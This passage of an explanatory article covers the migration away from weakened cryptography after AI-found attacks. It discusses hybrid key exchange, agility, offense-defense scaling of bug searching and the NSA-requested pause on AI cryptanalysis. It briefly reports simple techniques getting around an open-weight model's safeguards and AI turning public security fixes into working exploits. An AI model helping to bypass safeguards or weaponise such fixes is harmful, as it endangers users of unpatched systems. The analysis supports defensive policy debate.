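The web has become much better at this kind of change since Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in 2017, 12 years after the first attack on SHA-1. But this change is easier than the post-quantum one, because browsers and servers have supported P-384 and RSA for years. It also doesn't protect against quantum computers, which would break both. It covers only publicly trusted authorities, so a company with its own private authority can keep using P-256.

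A typical web connection carries about five signatures and two public keys, which take up roughly 450 bytes with P-256 and about 14,700 with the smallest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum algorithm. Chrome plans to avoid most of this increase with Merkle Tree Certificates, which Google expects to be available early in 2027. A certificate authority combines the fingerprints of many certificates in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint is left, and signs only that one. If a browser already has the final fingerprint, a site can prove that its certificate was among a million others by sending 20 intermediate fingerprints, or 640 bytes. Other major browsers have announced support, but the system is not yet in large-scale use.

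### Hybrids

The most common hybrid key exchange combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM-768. The browser and server run both exchanges, which produce two secret numbers, and calculate the encryption key from the two together:

key = KDF(secret from Curve25519, secret from ML-KEM).

A key derivation function (KDF) scrambles its inputs so that someone who knows only one of them learns nothing useful about the result. An attacker therefore has to break both exchanges.

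The extra protection adds little overhead. The two sides exchange about 2,300 bytes instead of 64, and the additional computation takes a fraction of a millisecond on an ordinary computer. The cryptographers' review group advises choosing the highest security level an application can support, and using the largest version of ML-KEM would add less than another 900 bytes. The extra data is trivial for a laptop but can matter for a sensor that sends a few bytes at a time over a slow radio link.

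Hybrids also need more code, which can contain new bugs, and developers have to maintain both algorithms and the part that combines them. Hybrids are still worth using as long as people have doubts about both algorithms, as they do in December 2026.

Hybrid signatures are harder to get right. A document can carry both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature, but this helps only if the recipient requires both to be valid. If the recipient accepts either one, a forger needs to fake only the weaker one.

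### What cryptographic agility costs

Hybrids give defenders more time, but someone still has to replace an algorithm after it fails. Cryptographic agility makes this easier. In TLS, for example, the browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and the server picks one, so either side can add a new algorithm and still connect to computers that have not changed yet. Estonia could keep using its identity cards despite the flaw in their RSA keys because the cards already supported elliptic curves.

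An organization has to know which cryptographic algorithms it uses before it can replace them. In its December advisory, the NSA tells network operators to start with an inventory of their public-key algorithms. Old programs may contain cryptography that nobody documented, and a company may depend on suppliers who will not say what is in their products. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the work will be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organizations without much money or staff.

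Agility also creates a security risk, because a system that can switch algorithms may be able to switch to a weaker one. In 2015, researchers disclosed Logjam, an attack that made browsers and servers use a weak form of key exchange left over from American export rules of the 1990s. Both supported strong algorithms but still accepted the old one.

WireGuard, a popular program for private networks, avoids this by offering a single set of algorithms. If one fails, WireGuard's developers have to publish a new version of the protocol, and every user has to install it. That works well when one group controls both ends of a connection but would be impractical for the web. For most systems, the safest compromise is to support few algorithms, have a tested replacement ready and set a date for removing the old one.

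The replacement should also use different mathematics. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices, so one discovery could weaken both. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC, a key-exchange scheme based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM, and expected to publish the standard in 2027. Systems built today that can support only one post-quantum algorithm won't be able to use HQC.

### What cannot move easily

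Devices with cryptography built into their hardware are the most obvious obstacle. Many computers contain a TPM, a security chip that stores keys so that malicious software can't copy them. Garrett writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. A company could switch its older machines from P-256 to RSA, but RSA signing is much slower, which matters if the chip has to sign every request.

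Keeping a P-256 key in the chip may still be the better choice. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the chip is a weaker point than the curve, and a strong key stored on an ordinary disk would be even easier to steal. But nobody outside a small group knows what an attack on P-256 would cost, so companies have to decide without the most important figure.

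Devices that check software updates can be harder to fix, because many have the manufacturer's public key burned into the chip, where an update cannot replace it. If someone can forge signatures for that key, the device will accept malicious software for as long as it is in use. A car built in 2027 with such a chip might still be on the road in 2042. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Android 17 is adding quantum-resistant signatures to protect the start-up process. Such protection is much easier to build into new devices than to add to old ones. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports an NSA warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The January purchasing rule is meant to stop agencies from buying more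 such equipment.

Switching an encrypted archive to a new public-key algorithm is easier than it looks. An archive usually encrypts its files with AES and uses public-key cryptography only to protect the short AES keys. Its owner can protect those keys again with ML-KEM without re-encrypting terabytes of files. This does not protect copies that an intruder has already taken, because those copies include the keys under their old, weaker protection.

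Old signed documents are an exception to the rule that signatures can wait. Once an algorithm fails, someone could forge a contract and date it to 2020. An archive can prevent this by signing fingerprints of its documents with a new algorithm while the old one is still trustworthy, which proves the real documents existed before forgery was possible. Many archives have no one responsible for doing this.

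Blockchains may have the hardest migration, since no company can replace their users' keys. Bitcoin's developers could add a post-quantum signature scheme, but each owner would then have to move their coins to a new key. The new signatures would also be far larger, and Bitcoin can record only a limited amount of data every ten minutes. Owners who have lost their keys or died without passing them on cannot move their coins. Many of the oldest bitcoins, including those attributed to Bitcoin's inventor, are recorded with their public keys, so a practical attack on Bitcoin's elliptic curve would let a thief take them. Users could agree to freeze such coins in advance, but owners who were merely slow to act would lose theirs too.

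## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An AI system that finds a flaw can help attackers exploit it and defenders fix it. As these systems improve and become cheaper, both sides will search more thoroughly, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Better searching helps defenders most when a program has few bugs and its users install fixes quickly, but it helps attackers when repairs take years. Who gains more also depends on who has the best AI systems and what their owners allow people to do with them. Companies, cryptographers and the American government were arguing about this in December 2026.

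### When more searching helps the defender

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. Earlier definitions often assumed a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needed $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, $6 million would overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that the ratio can change. For example, a wall along half a border does little because an invader can go around it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful.

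They applied the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker searches hard enough to find A of them, and the defender finds D. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds a random selection, the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N.

The table shows the outcome for 100 flaws if both sides search equally hard. The last column, which is not in the paper, assumes that each side has the stated chance of finding each flaw.

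| Share of flaws each side finds | Expected flaws that only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 4.8 | 99.2% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

At first, both sides gain from searching, but the attacker gains more because the two rarely find the same flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has fixed so many that the number the attacker can exploit starts to fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a simple model of a ground invasion, where a defender with enough troops leaves no weak points along the front.

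The last column is less encouraging for cryptography, where one flaw may be enough. The Botan bug alone let an attacker impersonate websites. An attacker is almost certain to find at least one flaw the defender missed until both sides find well over 95 percent of flaws, although the expected number of such flaws starts to fall much earlier. Even an attacker who finds only one flaw in ten has a 39 percent chance of finding one missed by a defender who finds 95 percent.

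Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that a flaw found by a defender is unlikely to be one that an attacker also knows about, so looking for flaws does little to protect anyone. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his conclusion holds when both sides find few flaws, but not when defenders find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-term effect of automated searching was ambiguous, but that defenders would clearly benefit if their tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

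### Why small programs are easier to clean up

If a program has N bugs and a defender finds each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the defender finds all of them is p^N.

| Bugs in the program | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% | 37% |

A defender who has a 95 percent chance of removing each bug will leave five out of 100 on average, and has only a 0.6 percent chance of removing them all. Raising the chance per bug to 99.9 percent makes a clean program likely. So does starting with fewer bugs. With only ten, a defender with a 95 percent chance per bug removes them all about 60 percent of the time.

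A defender might find 99.9 percent of the bugs by searching repeatedly. Ten independent searches that each found half the bugs would together miss one in 1,024. But repeated searches with the same AI system are not independent, because a system that misses a type of bug once will probably miss it again.

A defender is also less likely to find every bug when some are harder to find than others. Suppose a defender is certain to find 90 of 100 bugs but has an even chance of finding each of the other ten. The average success rate is still 95 percent, but the chance of finding all 100 is 0.1 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if every bug were equally hard to find.

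Overlap between the two sides' discoveries helps the defender. Suppose there are 100 bugs and the defender has fixed 50. If both sides use similar tools and find the easiest bugs first, an attacker who also finds 50 has none left to use. If both sides found bugs at random, the attacker would have 25 left on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might produce more overlap than human searchers do, and the overlapping bug reports for wolfSSL are limited evidence for this. But overlap helps only if the defender searches first and fixes the bugs, and an attacker with a better tool can still find bugs that the defender's tool missed.

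The calculation's most misleading assumption is that defenders fix everything they find. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed only about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported. If a defender found 95 of 100 bugs and fixed 12 percent of those, about 89 would remain, so a better search tool would hardly help. Maintainers of cryptographic libraries fix a larger share of serious bugs.

Programmers also keep adding bugs. If they add 20 a year and a yearly search removes 95 percent of those present, the program will contain about one bug right after each search and 21 just before the next. Searching each change before release would avoid most of that increase.

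This reasoning doesn't apply neatly to the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on. A program has a finite number of bugs, and fixing one leaves one fewer, but nobody knows how many ways there are to attack an elliptic curve. A defender who finds an attack can't repair the curve and can only switch to different mathematics, preferably before anyone depends on the curve.

### The case for defenders

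Cryptographic programs can be unusually small. The original Linux version of WireGuard has about 4,000 lines of code, while OpenSSL has roughly half a million. Suppose, for illustration, that both had one bug per thousand lines and a defender had a 99 percent chance of finding and fixing each bug. The chance of fixing them all would be 96 percent for WireGuard and under 1 percent for OpenSSL. OpenSSL does far more than WireGuard, but many of its users need only a fraction of its features.

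Defenders can also get the best AI systems first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and developers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software with it. An attacker without a comparable model could not have found as many so quickly. Defenders have other advantages that will last longer. They know what their code is supposed to do, they can search it before release, and they can rewrite a part that keeps producing bugs.

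Better cryptanalysis most clearly favors defenders when it is used to review a design before adoption. When Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, the designers withdrew the scheme, and nobody had to replace a key. If the same attack had been found ten years after standardization, every device that used HAWK would have needed to be changed, and attackers might have been able to forge signatures in the meantime.

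Matthew Green made a broader version of this argument in July 2026, after the HAWK and AES results. He wrote that the world was already replacing RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum algorithms, so there could be no better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis. If AI breaks some of the candidates, cryptographers can choose others and have more confidence in the ones that survive. Green worried less about symmetric ciphers. Their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle, whereas public-key cryptography needs mathematics with enough structure to let the private key's holder reverse a calculation that nobody else can. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and too few mathematicians have studied them to rule out better attacks.

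He allowed that good timing would not help in one case, where AI undermines all the hard problems behind public-key cryptography. Two people could then still encrypt messages with AES, but they would need another way to agree on a key, such as meeting in person.

Events since July have partly supported Green. The weaknesses announced in December were in algorithms that organizations already planned to retire, and the post-quantum replacements were ready. But some of those replacements were already deployed. ML-KEM was protecting a large share of web traffic when Anthropic published its lattice attack in November, so cryptographers could no longer easily reconsider it. Green's argument is now stronger for signatures than for key exchange, because most organizations have not yet replaced their signature algorithms.

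### The case for attackers

Defenders' early access is temporary, which weakens their position. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived," and examined one of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Z.ai released it in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger, but it also acknowledged that defenders can use the same model.

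Two groups without products to sell have estimated how far open-weight models are behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on scores from an index of cybersecurity tests compiled by Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that estimate to October 16, 2026, and lists an average gap of four months for AI abilities overall. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's estimate was for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are older than GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap widened or narrowed during 2026.

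These tests measure general hacking skill, which only roughly indicates skill at cryptanalysis. The closest direct evidence comes from *CryptanalysisBench*, where GLM-5.2 broke about three quarters as many schemes with known attacks as Mythos 5 did. That result doesn't show whether an open-weight model could repeat the discoveries announced in December. The companies made those discoveries with unreleased models, which are ahead of the public models that Epoch AI and AISI used for comparison, so the delay could be longer.

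Six to seven months is enough time for careful maintainers to fix a bug, since wolfSSL and OpenSSL have fixed serious ones within about six weeks. Users often need longer, and some had still not replaced Debian's weak keys after almost six months. Replacing an algorithm takes far longer than seven months. Early access can therefore protect an ordinary web browser from a new bug, but it can do little for equipment that owners update once a year or not at all.

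Attackers may not need to find the bug themselves. Open-source developers usually make a fix public before they ship it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether AI could exploit that delay. Using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet released to users, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it, but here the attacker learned where to look from the defender's fix. Mozilla can respond by shortening the delay, but a car manufacturer that has to test a new version of wolfSSL for months before installing it has fewer options.

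Early access helps even less with recorded traffic. In the earlier example, the company's recorded messages would be exposed for up to eight years. Keeping the attack from everyone else for another six months would shorten that only to seven and a half.

Attackers would also benefit if AI found weaknesses in the post-quantum replacement algorithms. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that these may prove insecure too. That is possible, but the evidence so far does not make it likely for ML-KEM. The more immediate problem is that an organization can migrate at great expense and still have to do it again.

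An open-weight model helps an intelligence agency less than it helps a criminal group, because the agency can already hire cryptanalysts and rent large amounts of computing power. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that governments no longer think they can reserve AI's offensive abilities for well-meaning users. That is probably right for software bugs, but a few companies still have a lead in new mathematics, and the dispute there is about how they should use it.

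### Who may search for weaknesses

On November 30, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, the reason was that a major breakthrough could "melt the internet." Three days later, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request.

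Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said Google had also nearly halted its cryptography research in November. One of them said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. The NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules that would require American security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and have companies limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

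In their December 5 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause. They also defended testing for such weaknesses, arguing that finding them early gives defenders time to act. That argument is hard to reconcile with stopping the research, unless the companies regard the pause as temporary or could not object to it publicly.

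On a podcast broadcast the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what, and when.

There is a reasonable case for restrictions. A broken algorithm may take years to replace, so publishing an attack on it would help attackers long before defenders could respond. Unpublished attacks can also leak, and each new one gives thieves and foreign agencies more to steal. If organizations are already abandoning elliptic curves as fast as they can, a better attack may not speed them up. Restrictions on commercial models also make sense as a delay, because a customer who can't use the best American model has to wait for an open-weight one or find another route.

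Shafi Goldwasser (2026), an MIT cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, accepts part of this case. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she supports closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and careful disclosure when defenders need time. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust modern cryptography because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their statement.

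Whether she is right depends mainly on how soon someone else would make the same discoveries. Public evidence suggests it could be soon. A researcher using GPT-5.6 had drafted a different attack on HAWK before Anthropic announced its own, and Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses they disclosed in December. Both examples involve leading American models, so they are weaker evidence about what Chinese or open-weight models can find. Still, other researchers now know that widely deployed cryptography has weaknesses to find, and that may be the most useful hint they could get.

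A pause also uses up the defenders' lead. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, about two thirds of the lead has gone without anyone using it to look for weaknesses. On Barry's estimate for open-weight models, the share would be closer to a third. Models can keep improving during a pause, so the lead could return when the research resumes, but defenders will have had less warning of any weaknesses found then.

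Stopping all cryptographic research would treat very different projects alike. Another attack on elliptic curves might do little for defenders who are already replacing them. Attacks on ML-DSA or HQC would be valuable now because many organizations have not yet committed to either and can still change their plans. A rule that discouraged both kinds of work would lose the benefit that Green expected from the migration. Rules based on security clearances would also exclude many people qualified to do this research. AI companies employ experts from around the world, and one source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

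Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. In his account of the December announcements, he criticized both the pause and the secrecy around the findings. The most useful technical information had come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, rather than NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to the most important event in their field if they spoke publicly.

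He thinks this makes people panic, and that panic is an expensive way to upgrade computers. He compared the likely result to the repairs made before 2000, when programmers had to fix software that stored years as two digits, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change can take important systems down. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

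His criticism is most convincing about the name of the affected algorithm and the approximate cost of an attack. Defenders need both, and an attacker would learn much less from them than from the method. Disclosing the name would still help rival researchers decide where to concentrate. But after Schneier's report and Chrome's decision about P-256, anyone looking for a weakness already has a good idea where to start, while a hospital or a small manufacturer may not know what to do.

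The NSA's proposed first look raises a separate problem, because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it learned of an attack before anyone else, it would have a reason to delay disclosure and use the attack. It could also have a good reason to delay, such as giving the owners of military networks time to change their keys. Outsiders could not tell which reason explained a delay, and after Dual EC many would assume the NSA was using the attack.

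### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The American government has tried to control cryptographic research before. According to a conference keynote published by Signal, it asserted an effective monopoly on encryption and deprived the academic field of research until its control loosened somewhat in the 1970s.

In 1977, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen warned the IEEE, an engineers' association, that presenting cryptographic research at international meetings might violate arms-export law. Hellman presented his group's work anyway. The next year, the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices, then withdrew them after protests. In the early 1980s, the NSA and academics agreed that researchers could voluntarily send the agency papers to review before publication. This arrangement resembles the first look the NSA now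 wants, but researchers could ignore the agency's advice.

During the 1990s, the U.S. government concentrated on controlling encryption products. Export rules limited much of the encryption software that American companies could sell abroad to 40-bit keys, which were short enough that someone could try every one. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while giving officials a way to recover the keys. Companies objected that foreign competitors would sell stronger products, and civil-liberties groups challenged the export rules in court. The government gave up on Clipper and relaxed most of the export rules in 2000. The weak algorithms left over from those rules made the Logjam attack possible 15 years later.

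The earlier controls kept strong encryption from people who wanted to protect themselves, while the proposed ones are meant to keep attacks from people who might use them, which is easier to justify. The proposed controls might also be easier to enforce for a while. A mathematician in the 1970s needed only paper and a library, but today's strongest models run in the data centers of a few companies that the government can contact directly. That advantage will shrink as open-weight models improve.

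Secrecy has not stopped outsiders from making the same discoveries. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a version of RSA in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented it independently in 1977. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of the academic literature for about 16 years, until outsiders rediscovered it. We know of these cases only because governments and companies eventually revealed them, so they can't show how long the best-kept secrets last. But the outsiders took between four and 16 years without AI, and many organizations would need at least four years to replace their cryptography.
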